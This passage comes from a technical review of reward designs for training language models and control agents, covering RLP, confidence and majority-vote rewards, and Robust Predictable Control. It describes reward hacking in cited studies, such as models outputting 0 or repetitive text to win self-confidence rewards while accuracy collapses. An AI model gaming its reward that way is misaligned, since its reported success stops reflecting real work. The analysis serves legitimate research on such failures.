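where p is the current model and p̄ is a baseline that predicts without a thought. If the baseline gives the real token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises it to 0.6, the reward is log₂(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.6 bits. If the thought makes the model confident in a different token and leaves the real one with 0.05, the reward is −2 bits.

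The reward is the number of bits saved on the token, as in Schmidhuber's formula, but here the saving comes from predicting with a thought rather than without one. The thought can run to 2,048 tokens, and its length is not counted, so the reward does not favour shorter thoughts. Ignoring the length is defensible in coding terms, because a receiver with the same model and the same random numbers could regenerate the thought instead of receiving it.

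The baseline is a slowly changing average of the model's past parameters. After each training step, each baseline parameter becomes a weighted average of its old value (99.9%) and the current model's value (0.1%). Hatamizadeh and colleagues say this lag keeps the comparison informative and helps prevent reward hacking.

Their equations suggest that the baseline does neither. For each position the model samples a group of G thoughts, usually 16. RLP computes their advantages as GRPO does, except that it multiplies each thought's difference from the mean by G / (G − 1) instead of dividing it by the standard deviation. All the thoughts in a group share one baseline value, so subtracting the mean removes it, just as it removed −Φ(s_0) under GRPO, and any other shared value would produce the same update. The researchers tested several settings for how quickly the baseline follows the model and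 chose the one with the highest average score. The averages ranged from 38.8 to 39.5. If their code follows the published algorithm, something other than the baseline must have caused that spread, such as chance differences between runs.

The cancellation also means training compares each thought only with the other thoughts. In the paper's example, four thoughts have rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. All of them make the prediction worse, but the last has an advantage of +0.33, so training makes it more likely. The researchers correctly point out that this still increases the average reward, but it does not teach the model to skip thinking when thinking doesn't help.

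### What the RLP experiments found

The most useful comparison started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. The researchers trained it with RLP on 170 million tokens of text containing questions and reasoning. Sampling thoughts takes a lot of computation, so they also ran ordinary next-token training on 6 billion tokens from the same dataset, which they estimate uses about as much. The average covers mathematics and science benchmarks, with science counted twice, once for each of two ways of sampling answers.

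| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Tokens of text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, same text | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, similar computation | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

With similar computation, RLP led by 5.3 percentage points overall and was ahead in both mathematics and science. The estimate of computation also favours the rival method, because it assumes that generating a token takes as much computation as training on one. An appendix gives a lead of 7.8 points, but that figure uses the score of a run on different data.

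Training on text from a web crawl instead gave 42.1%, so the gain does not depend on carefully prepared reasoning data. This is some evidence of generalisation, since predicting web text is different from solving mathematics problems. But RLP also trains the model to write long thoughts, so some of the gain could come from longer answers at test time. When the researchers limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5%, far below the untrained model's.

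In a longer run on a billion tokens of general text, RLP averaged 38.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, and next-token training on the same text averaged 36.9%. (The paper prints lower averages because it divides the five scores by six.) The gap was larger in science, where RLP scored 39.7% and next-token training 32.0%, but about a third of that gap arose because the baseline, next-token training, lowered the original model's science score. After both models had the same further training on worked examples and verifiable rewards, RLP led by 1.7 points in mathematics and 3.0 in science. The RLP and next-token runs used equal amounts of text but different amounts of computation.

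For a larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, the gain from RLP shrank even more after further training. RLP initially raised the average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. After the same further training, the averages were 65.3% without RLP and 68.1% with it. Most of the original gain therefore probably reflects abilities that the later training would have added anyway. On one of the two science averages, the model without RLP scored higher, at 66.9% against 64.8%.

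RLP's evaluation lacks two controls from the first section. Its scores are averaged over several samples from each trained model, not over several training runs. It also doesn't compare RLP with task reward applied at the same stage using the same amount of computation, so RLP's gain over next-token prediction doesn't show that it beats task reward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) shows that such a run is possible by applying verifiable rewards part-way through pre-training, in models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. Success in those runs depended mainly on the mix of training text, not on model size.

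The closest independent test is *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026). They rewarded each chain of thought with the log-probability the model gave to a reference answer after it, and subtracted the average reward of the other attempts at the same question. This gives the same advantage formula as RLP once RLP's baseline cancels. The main differences are that they used whole answers instead of single tokens, and also trained the model directly to produce those answers.

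On mathematics problems with checkable answers, this reward matched or beat the usual reward of 1 or 0. On long answers that no program could check, including proofs, it only matched ordinary training on the answers without any reasoning. The chains of thought shrank early and stayed very short, and rewarding length to prevent this hurt performance. Direct training on the answers, which RLP does not include, may have made the thoughts unnecessary. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a prediction reward will teach useful reasoning from every kind of text.

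### Why real text is hard to game

A model rewarded for confidence in its own answer can earn more by becoming surer of a wrong one. Under RLP, the document determines the correct token, and the reward falls when the model shifts probability to any other token. The model writes its thought before it sees the token, so it cannot copy the answer into the thought. The designer chooses the documents, which avoids the noisy TV problem because the model can't seek out random noise. But the model also can't seek out things to learn, as the agent does in Schmidhuber's proposal.

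The earlier *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the same protection but a cruder reward. The model reasons about the next token and is rewarded only if its prediction is correct. *LoopRPT* (2026) extends this method to models that repeatedly refine an internal state instead of writing out their reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with Reinforcement Pre-Training on the same data, rewarding the same number of tokens. RLP scored 46.0% against 36.7% in mathematics and 38.8% against 34.4% in science.

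One objection to both is that text usually has several valid continuations. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues that this makes next-token rewards only a proxy, unlike rewards for solving mathematics problems with definite answers. The objection is weaker against RLP because its logarithmic reward penalises unjustified confidence. Suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next. A reward for exact matches averages 0.5 whether the model is undecided or committed to one of them. With a logarithmic reward, the average loss is 1 bit if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, but 1.74 bits if it gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1. Even so, predicting text well is not the same as solving problems.

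The reward also doesn't check whether a thought is sound reasoning, because any string that raises the probability of the real token is rewarded. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and judged them relevant and well written. The one they print is about a news story on a school ornament competition, which breaks off just as it turns to the winning classes. The thought predicts that the article will add a detail, such as what those classes receive, and recommends keeping a neutral tone. This is a sensible forecast, but it contains little of the step-by-step reasoning that the benchmarks test.

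## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

While RLP scores a model's predictions of text that someone else wrote, other methods score a model's confidence in its own output, without comparing it to a document or reference answer. These methods are attractive because trusted answers are expensive to produce, and hard to obtain at all for problems that few people can solve.

A confidence reward is also a compression reward, because a text to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits in a code built from that model. A 20-token answer takes 20 bits if each token has probability 0.5, and about 3 bits if each has probability 0.9. Schmidhuber's curious agent would choose a dark room, where its observations are predictable, if its designer rewarded compression instead of progress in compression. A language model can similarly earn a high reward by writing completely predictable text,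 because it writes the text that determines its reward.

### Five measures of confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the output, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, p_t(v) is the probability the model gave to token v at position t, and p(y_t) is the probability it gave to the token it wrote there.

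| Measure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p(y_1) × p(y_2) × … × p(y_T) |
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) Σ_t log₂ p(y_t) |
| Token entropy (negative) | (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log₂ p_t(v) |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v (1/V) log₂((1/V) / p_t(v)) |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 |

Sequence probability depends on the total code length of the output, and mean log-probability is minus the number of bits per token. Both use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, while token entropy and self-certainty use the whole distribution over possible tokens at each position. Suppose there are four possible tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Whichever token the model picks, the entropy is 1.36 bits and the self-certainty, which measures the distance from a uniform distribution, is 0.62 bits. The log-probability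 is −0.51 if the model picks the likely token and −3.32 if it picks any other.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO, partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long outputs than measures based on perplexity (a function of the mean log-probability) or entropy.

Majority voting treats the group's most common answer as correct and ignores token probabilities. Suppose four attempts at a problem give the answers 12, 12, 12 and 15, and the right answer is 15. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.58 and the right one −1.73.

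Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a high sequence probability or low entropy does not mean that an answer is likely to be correct. These rewards can help only to the extent that a model's confidence is already correlated with its correctness.

### Why training sharpens existing preferences

He and colleagues analyse voting in detail. They assume that training maximises the expected reward minus b times the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, which measures how far the new policy has moved. The best policy under this objective takes the reference policy's probability for each attempt, multiplies it by e^(r/b), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Voting pays 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest, so if that answer has share p under the reference policy, its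 new share is

p·e^(1/b) / (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

With b = 1, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64. If each new policy then serves as the next reference, the share rises to 0.83 and then to 0.93, and the code length of the answer falls from 1.32 bits to 0.10. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the answer is right, accuracy on the problem rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer started with a share of 30%, accuracy falls from 30% to about 3.5%.

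He et al. prove that the share of attempts reaching the most common answer approaches 1 if that answer stays the same and each update makes at least some minimum progress. They call this sharpening. Among the attempts that reach that answer, the relative probabilities stay as they were in the original model, so in this idealised setting the policy learns no new way of solving the problem.

They checked the two assumptions on four problems from MATH-500, sampling 1,024 attempts per step. The most common answer to each problem started with a share of only 7% to 15%. The same answer remained the most common throughout, and after 50 steps its share was at least 98.5% on every problem.

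The proof replaces the reference policy after every round. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. But a fixed reference helps only if b is large enough. The default runs had no KL penalty, and adding one with b = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The researchers attribute this to competing pressures during training, but the penalty may simply have been far too weak to stop the sharpening. Under the formula, b = 0.005 allows the odds of the most common answer to grow by a factor of e^200.

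The theorem covers only voting. He and colleagues sketch a proof for rewards that always increase with the probability of the output, and they say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

### Early gains and later collapse

Their main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 maths problems, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. One run rewarded agreement with the majority answer, and another rewarded agreement with the correct answer. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and the 2023 AMC contest, with accuracy averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

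At first, voting matched or exceeded training on true answers on all three tests. Then the voting reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. More attempts make the vote more reliable, but they also made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data. Even when the researchers combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

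*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on science questions with a voting reward, Qwen2.5-3B had to find the mass of sucrose needed for a solution and the maximum speed of a wheel. Its reasoning reached the right answers, 68.4 g and τ₀/k, but it then gave 0 as the final answer to both questions. It received the full reward each time because all its other attempts also ended in 0. This is an example of the dark-room problem, since an answer that is always 0 takes almost no bits to encode.

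Some models collapsed much sooner than others. He and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of attempts that receive the same reward from the vote as from the true answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell almost to zero by step 200, while for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with additional training on worked reasoning, it stayed above 0.8 throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The researchers therefore suggest choosing which model to train by first training each one on voting rewards until it collapses. This used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven on true answers, though seven models are a small sample for testing whether the method predicts those gains reliably.

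### How each measure fails

Rewarding sequence probability led to very short answers, because multiplying token probabilities penalises every extra token, even one the model is confident in. A 10-token guess with a probability of 0.8 per token scores 0.107, while a 100-token derivation with 0.97 per token scores 0.048. The effect is similar to a length penalty, except that nobody chose its size and it applies whether or not the answer is correct.

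Mean log-probability and token entropy led to repetition instead. Both average over tokens, so a model can improve its score by adding text that is easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token solution takes 0.5 bits per token. If the model then repeats a phrase for 900 tokens at 0.01 bits each, the total rises from 50 bits to 59, but the average falls from 0.5 to 0.059. He and colleagues suggest that averaging would fix the bias towards short answers that comes from rewarding a low total, but on their own evidence it could encourage repetition.

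Self-certainty and voting declined most slowly, and with tuned settings neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He et al. suggest that self-certainty pushes the policy less aggressively than probability does, and that voting avoids artefacts in individual tokens because it compares only final answers. GRPO may also contribute to the difference, because a unanimous vote produces no update, while confidence scores almost always differ slightly between attempts and so keep changing the policy.

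The paper's claim that all these methods eventually collapse is weakest for self-certainty. In the paper's appendix, training with self-certainty stayed stable at every number of attempts tested but brought no significant improvement. Longer runs might have collapsed too, although a reward that changes the model little also leaves less improvement to lose.

### Do the gains carry over to other problems?

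He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, with mean log-probability as the reward. After each pass, they checked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Training changed whether this answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model just became more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong.

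Training could still help on other problems. The researchers picked six problems on which the most confident attempt was usually wrong and trained on each one separately. After this training, the greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The paper calls this out-of-distribution generalisation, but all eight problems come from the same benchmark. Training directly on the two test problems had also corrected them, so the model's confidence already favoured correct attempts there. The result shows that sharpening on one problem can correct the answer to another, but not that it helps on problems where the model's confidence favours wrong attempts.

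Another experiment used 32 training problems, chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its answers. After 100 steps, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32 problems. But scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved, and the model did not collapse.

The correctness of the rewarded answers cannot explain this gain. Early improvement may come from learning the expected output format, a possibility He and colleagues mention in discussing earlier work. Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that other researchers have found that even random rewards can help some base models. Repeating the experiment with scrambled rewards would show whether the improvement depended on agreement between attempts.

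The largest gains came from test-time training, in which a model trains on the test problems without their answers. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using votes among its own answers as the reward, its average accuracy on single attempts reached 68.1%. The original model scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 attempts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%.

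Sharpening alone cannot produce this result, because moving every problem towards its original majority answer could not raise the score above that of the original vote. The most common answer must have changed on some problems, perhaps because of what the model learned from other problems. For the larger model, the difference is about five problems out of 30. But the model was trained on the same problems it was scored on. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 gives a better test of generalisation, and it also improved accuracy on AIME 2024, with no sign of collapse.

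### Why more training problems can make collapse more likely

Those successful runs all used small sets of problems. To isolate the effect of size, He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 600 steps and 32 problems per step in every run. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The 32-problem and 512-problem results held across three random seeds. The pattern is surprising because the model practised each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about 38 times in the set of 512.

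He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems leads the model to memorise their answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 training problems and twice that with 512.

Ding offers a more specific explanation, in which the problems affect one another because they share the network's parameters. In the simplest version, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds that the model answers + to problem i are

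z_i = u_i + c·v

where u_i belongs to that problem, v is common to all of them, and c sets how strongly v affects each one. The shared term stands for anything that moves every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for answering 0.

Suppose the model answers + 62% of the time on half the problems and − 62% of the time on the other half. A small random change in v towards + makes the votes for + more decisive and the votes for − less decisive. On balance, the votes then move v further towards +. With three attempts per problem, this feedback continues until the more common answers reach a share of about 79%. Above that share, the votes move v back.

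The outcome depends on which process is faster. Each problem receives only 1/N of the training signal, so the time it takes to become confident grows with N. The shared term receives the signal from every problem, and its growth rate does not depend on N. More problems therefore give a shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

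N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (c²·G)

where δ is the size of the initial random change and G is a number that shrinks to zero as the starting confidence approaches 79%.

In simulations with c = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the critical number of problems was about 536. Above it, the voting reward reached 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Ding chose the value of c, so the closeness of 536 to the range of 128 to 512 that He and colleagues found means little. The result that models starting above 79% never collapsed, even with 16,384 problems, is more informative. It fits the finding that models with more training on reasoning tend to last longer before collapsing.

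Ding then tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version had almost no parameter direction that moved all answers together, and it collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared term back, the network collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in these networks.

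The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding first trained each network briefly on true labels. Predictions based on measurements taken at that point, before training with votes began, were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so it is unclear how much of the collapse in Qwen or Llama comes from this mechanism. The theory is also about voting, and does not cover the short or repetitive outputs that other measures produced.

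Ding added a reward for variety across problems to stop the Transformer from giving the same answer to all of them. The answers became varied, but accuracy stayed near chance. The network had settled on another rule, which produced a balanced mix of answers but had nothing to do with the sums.

### Checks outside the model

He and colleagues conclude that rewards need a source outside the model's own confidence. They recommend unlabelled text, as RLP uses, or problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Unlike a vote, a proof checker or a set of program tests does not become less reliable as the model changes. But a checker can still be too lax, like the plain verifier that accepted lists of labels in the train puzzles.

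Their own experiment on this point used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's judgement of its own solutions as the reward. This gave higher accuracy on new puzzles than the mean log-probability reward. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered and true performance kept rising.

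This only partly supports using outside checks, because the model was still judging its own answers. The smaller base model succeeded with one wording of the checking instructions and failed with another, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. A program that evaluates the arithmetic would not depend on the wording.

Ding did not test externally checked rewards, and says only that training with labels requires a trusted answer for every problem. An outside check would stop a model from earning rewards for agreeing with itself on a wrong answer, but different problems would still share the model's parameters. Ding cites work by Mingyuan Fan and colleagues, who found that training on true labels can also make a model concentrate on the solutions it happens to sample, and that this collapse can spread between related problems.

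## Robust Predictable Control: charging a policy for the information it uses

Confidence rewards fail when a model can earn them with predictable text that doesn't solve the problem. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) also favours predictability, but it keeps the task reward and subtracts a penalty for the information a policy takes from its observations. In the paper's example, a car's lane-keeping system receives millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few to steer, such as the car's orientation in its lane. A policy that uses many more bits risks depending on details that hold only in training.

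### What the policy pays for

The method, RPC for short, trains three networks together. An encoder turns each observation s into a code z, drawn with probability f(z | s). A second network chooses the action a from the code alone. A latent model predicts the next code from the current code and action, giving it probability m(z′ | z, a). The information cost of a step is

log f(z′ | s′) − log m(z′ | z, a)

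and the agent trains on the modified reward

r + k·(log m(z′ | z, a) − log f(z′ | s′))

where r is the task reward and k is the price per bit. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a payment with a refund, because the agent pays for the bits in the code and gets back those that it had predicted. A single step can have a negative cost, but the average over the codes that the encoder might draw is a KL divergence, which is never below zero.

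Suppose a driving agent's code has only two values, "road clear" and "car close", and the encoder always picks the right one. The latent model gives "road clear" a probability of 0.9. With a task reward of 1 and a price of 0.2 per bit, the step works out as follows:

| Next observation | f | m | Information cost (bits) | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, as predicted | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
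| Close car, a surprise | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.34 |

A standard information bottleneck has no latent model, so it compares every code with the same fixed distribution. If that distribution gives each value a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 1 bit for every observation. RPC gives a larger penalty for the surprise but a much smaller one for the usual case. If a close car really does appear 10% of the time, RPC's average penalty is 0.47 bits.

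The agent can reduce this penalty by making its encoder noisier. If the encoder encodes a close car correctly only 60% of the time, the average penalty for that observation falls from 3.32 bits to 1.08, but the policy receives the wrong code 40% of the time. The agent can also reduce the penalty by learning a more accurate latent model or by changing its behaviour, such as keeping to roads where other cars rarely appear.

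### Setting the price to meet a budget

The designer chooses a bit budget, C, and training finds the price. After each batch of experience, the price changes according to

log k ← log k + η·(average cost − C)

where η is a small learning rate. With a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, an average cost of 0.5 bits raises the price and an average cost of 0.1 bits lowers it. Eysenbach and colleagues start the price at one millionth. At their learning rate of 0.0003, it needs roughly 46,000 updates to reach 1, so the agent begins learning the task almost free of charge.

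An information budget is easier to reuse across tasks than a fixed penalty weight. If the designer doubles every task reward, the penalty per bit can double too, leaving the trade-off unchanged. The penalty also falls towards zero when the agent stays under budget, so the agent gains little from becoming ever more predictable, unlike with confidence rewards. But the penalty is not gated, so it applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies using few bits often earn less task reward in training, a limitation they consider probably unavoidable.

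### How much return a bit buys

The first experiments compared the return (the total task reward in an episode) of several methods at the same number of bits per observation. Four tasks were simulated control problems in which the agent received measurements such as joint angles, and two used camera images. One baseline was the standard bottleneck. Another, based on *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also put the information cost in the reward but kept the fixed distribution. A third added a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations.

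RPC had the highest return on almost all tasks, especially with small budgets. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the results at 0.3 bits per observation were:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | 1,978 |
| The two other bottlenecks | about 530 |

RPC's return is nearly seven times that of the simpler bottlenecks, although the paper's abstract gives only "up to 5×". The recurrent network could in principle learn the same strategy, so it may score lower because it is hard to train. These runs, which used five seeds, are good evidence that predicting the next code lets a policy earn more return with a small information budget. They don't show that a budget helps on new tasks, because every method was scored on the task it was trained on.

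They also don't show that RPC beats task reward alone. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, made that comparison with 20 seeds per task. Their unconstrained baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm on which RPC builds. It adds a bonus for random actions but no charge for information. The table gives mean returns with 90% confidence intervals:

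| Task | RPC | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 26 ± 5 | 85 ± 17 |
| Hopper Stand | 568 ± 96 | 683 ± 114 |
| Walker Walk | 940 ± 21 | 962 ± 7 |
| Cheetah Run | 772 ± 57 | 811 ± 36 |
| Humanoid Walk | 53 ± 48 | 317 ± 93 |
| Quadruped Walk | 842 ± 77 | 738 ± 93 |

RPC's mean is lower on five of the six tasks, and clearly lower for the two humanoid robots, H1 and Humanoid. You et al. were promoting a rival method. They don't state RPC's bit budget, and a looser one might have narrowed the gap. They also ran the original RPC code, which scored below SAC on all six tasks.

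Their own method rewards actions that a network can predict from the previous action and two consecutive codes, without limiting what the policy observes. It had a higher mean return than SAC on all six tasks. They chose the reward's weight on those same tasks, which favours their method. Still, the result suggests that predictable behaviour doesn't have to reduce return. The loss of return may come from restricting the policy's information.

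### Robustness to disturbances

A robustness test keeps the goal the same and changes the conditions. Eysenbach and colleagues first removed observations at random from two running and walking robots that had never trained with gaps. RPC filled each gap with the code that its latent model predicted. The baselines included ordinary policies combined with separately trained models, and the bottleneck combined with a recurrent network. All methods did about equally well with every observation present, but RPC earned more reward than the others as larger shares went missing. The refund should encourage this behaviour, because RPC trains the policy and the latent model to agree.

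The theory offers less support than this experiment. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a policy acting without observations loses at most R_max·√(C/2) compared with the same policy acting with them, where R_max is the largest possible return and C is the total information cost of an episode. But once C exceeds 2, the bound allows a loss larger than R_max, so it guarantees nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, this happens when the information cost exceeds 0.02 per observation, and the experiments used budgets of 0.1 to 10.

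Other tests used Ant, a four-legged robot. An adversary made small changes to the robot's state or observations, choosing the most harmful ones. Policies that used fewer bits earned more reward under these attacks, while robots whose policies used 3 bits or more could end up on their backs. RPC policies also handled heavier bodies and slippery ground better than uncompressed policies did. The researchers changed weight and friction much more than earlier studies had, because ordinary training already handled smaller changes. These tests compared compressed policies only with uncompressed ones, so a standard bottleneck might have done just as well.

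You and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They tried 15 disturbances, including changes in body mass and noise in the actions or observations. RPC kept a larger share of its undisturbed return than SAC in every case, but only by 0.1 to 5.5 percentage points. SAC started from a higher return, so it still earned more under moderate observation noise, averaging 0.72 of the best method's undisturbed return against 0.57 for RPC.

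Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, found a similar pattern. One of their agents, which learned to predict its own action sequences, lost a smaller share of its return under observation noise than SAC did, but generally had a lower return without noise. Another agent, rewarded for action sequences that the file-compression program LZ4 could shorten, had the highest return at every noise level. However, its return fell to 28% of the noise-free level, slightly worse than SAC's 30%, so its advantage came largely from performing better without noise.

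### New levels, new layouts and new goals

These tests make the body heavier, but the task is still walking, so they give little evidence about whether a policy can do something new. Earlier bottleneck agents give better evidence about new surroundings. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) used the standard form of the bottleneck, with a fixed distribution. Its agent had to cross up to three rooms in a layout that changed every episode. It reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, while the other methods solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts.

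They also trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on new ones. The bottleneck improved on a strong baseline when they removed its random noise while the agent collected experience. Most of the other techniques they tried, including dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), did worse than the baseline, so adding noise alone does not explain the gain.

Igl and colleagues put the information penalty in the training loss rather than the reward. This trains their agent to simplify its current code, but not to avoid states where later observations will take many bits to encode. RPC includes future information penalties in its estimate of future reward, so it trains the agent to do both.

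*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) penalises an agent only for using information about its goal. Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, with the goal at one end of the crossbar. It can walk up the stem without knowing which end holds the goal, and needs to know only at the junction. The penalty encourages habits that work for many goals, with exceptions at decision states such as this junction.

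In one of their tests, an agent started in the centre of a grid of nine rooms and had to find an object in a randomly chosen outer room. After training in small rooms, it moved to larger ones:

| Agent | Success in medium rooms | Success in large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent given the goal | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot with no charge | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot with the charge | 81% | 61% |

The last two agents have the same architecture, so the charge appears to account for the 37-point gain in both settings. The trained agent moved through the centre of each room from doorway to doorway, a strategy that still works when the rooms are larger. The test covers new and larger layouts, but the task is still to find an object.

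The RPC experiment that came closest to testing new goals used a robot arm. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a policy to push an object to varying positions, then gave it new tasks, including pressing a button, opening a drawer and pushing around a wall. For each new task, they searched for one or two starting codes. The latent model then generated the later codes without further observations, and the policy turned them into actions for 75 or 100 steps at a time. In this hierarchical arrangement, each starting code acts as a reusable routine.

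This search learned the new tasks much faster than training from scratch, which eventually did better on the task with the wall. The other baselines were an untrained version of RPC and an arm that repeated a single action. None of the baselines had practised pushing, so the faster learning could come from that practice rather than from the charge for information. Comparing RPC with an uncompressed policy that had the same practice would separate the two effects, as the comparison with a zero-charge agent did for InfoBot.

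Eysenbach and colleagues give a generalisation bound that tightens as a policy uses fewer bits, but, like the Occam bound, it covers only tasks from the training distribution. A more fundamental problem is that the information a policy takes from observations while acting is different from what it memorised in training. A policy that has memorised the turns of one maze can follow them without looking and incur no information penalty, but it will fail in the next maze. The penalty discourages such memorisation only if the training tasks vary enough to make looking worthwhile. In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin never moved, so a penalty would have given the agent another reason to ignore it.

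### Caution and the avoidance of information

Two simulated driving tasks show most clearly how the information penalty changes behaviour. In the first, the agent earned reward for driving quickly and could overtake only by entering the oncoming lane. Policies with tighter information limits overtook fewer cars. In the second, which had no overtaking, an agent limited to 0.1 bits kept a longer following distance. It used more information when another car was within 15 metres, and avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. A walking robot with a compressed policy similarly took longer strides, because each contact with the ground required more information.

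The information penalty measures how unpredictable a state is, not how dangerous it is, even though the longer following distances it produces look like caution. A policy can therefore be penalised more in a harmless state than in a dangerous one that is perfectly predictable.

Suppose there is a prize worth 1 behind one of two doors, and a sign shows which. Both doors are equally likely in advance, and the agent pays for what it learns from the sign. It can read the sign imperfectly, using less than 1 bit. With the best trade-off at each price, the results are:

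| Price per bit | Chance of choosing the right door | Average reward after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.54 |

If a third door always gives 0.6, the agent still reads the sign when the information penalty has a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 2, it takes the certain 0.6, even though following the sign carries no risk and would bring a task reward of 1.

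Eysenbach and colleagues found that a running robot used more bits for observations that were more valuable for future reward, so RPC does not simply discard information. But the robot had no separate place to visit for information, so the experiment doesn't test this kind of avoidance. Avoidance could also do more harm during training than afterwards, because an agent that stays away from the sign while the penalty for using information is high may never learn how useful the sign is.

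The agent can also become predictable in ways unrelated to solving the task well. Saanum and colleagues note that an agent with a learned predictor may choose actions that signal what it will do next. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) rewards predictability directly, with a weight that sets how much task reward the agent should give up for it. An RPC agent can stay near a noisy TV without penalty because its encoder can ignore the screen, but it is penalised for using unpredictable information that it needs.

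In InfoBot's second stage, Goyal and colleagues reversed the incentive by freezing the trained encoder and using it to reward a new agent for visiting decision states, where information about the goal mattered most. In mazes with five rooms, this agent succeeded 85% of the time, against 54% for a curiosity bonus based on prediction and 0% for VIME. With three rooms, the curiosity bonus did slightly better, at 95% against 90%. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that an RPC agent could similarly seek as much information as possible while exploring, then use as little as possible in its final policy.

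## Rewarding shorter chains of thought

Robust Predictable Control limits the information that a policy takes in. With language models, researchers more often limit what the policy writes, by penalising the number of tokens in its chain of thought. They usually do this to save time and computation, since task reward does not encourage a model to stop early. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a model's text comes after the correct answer first appears. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the share was 55% on MATH-500 and 29% on AIME 2024.

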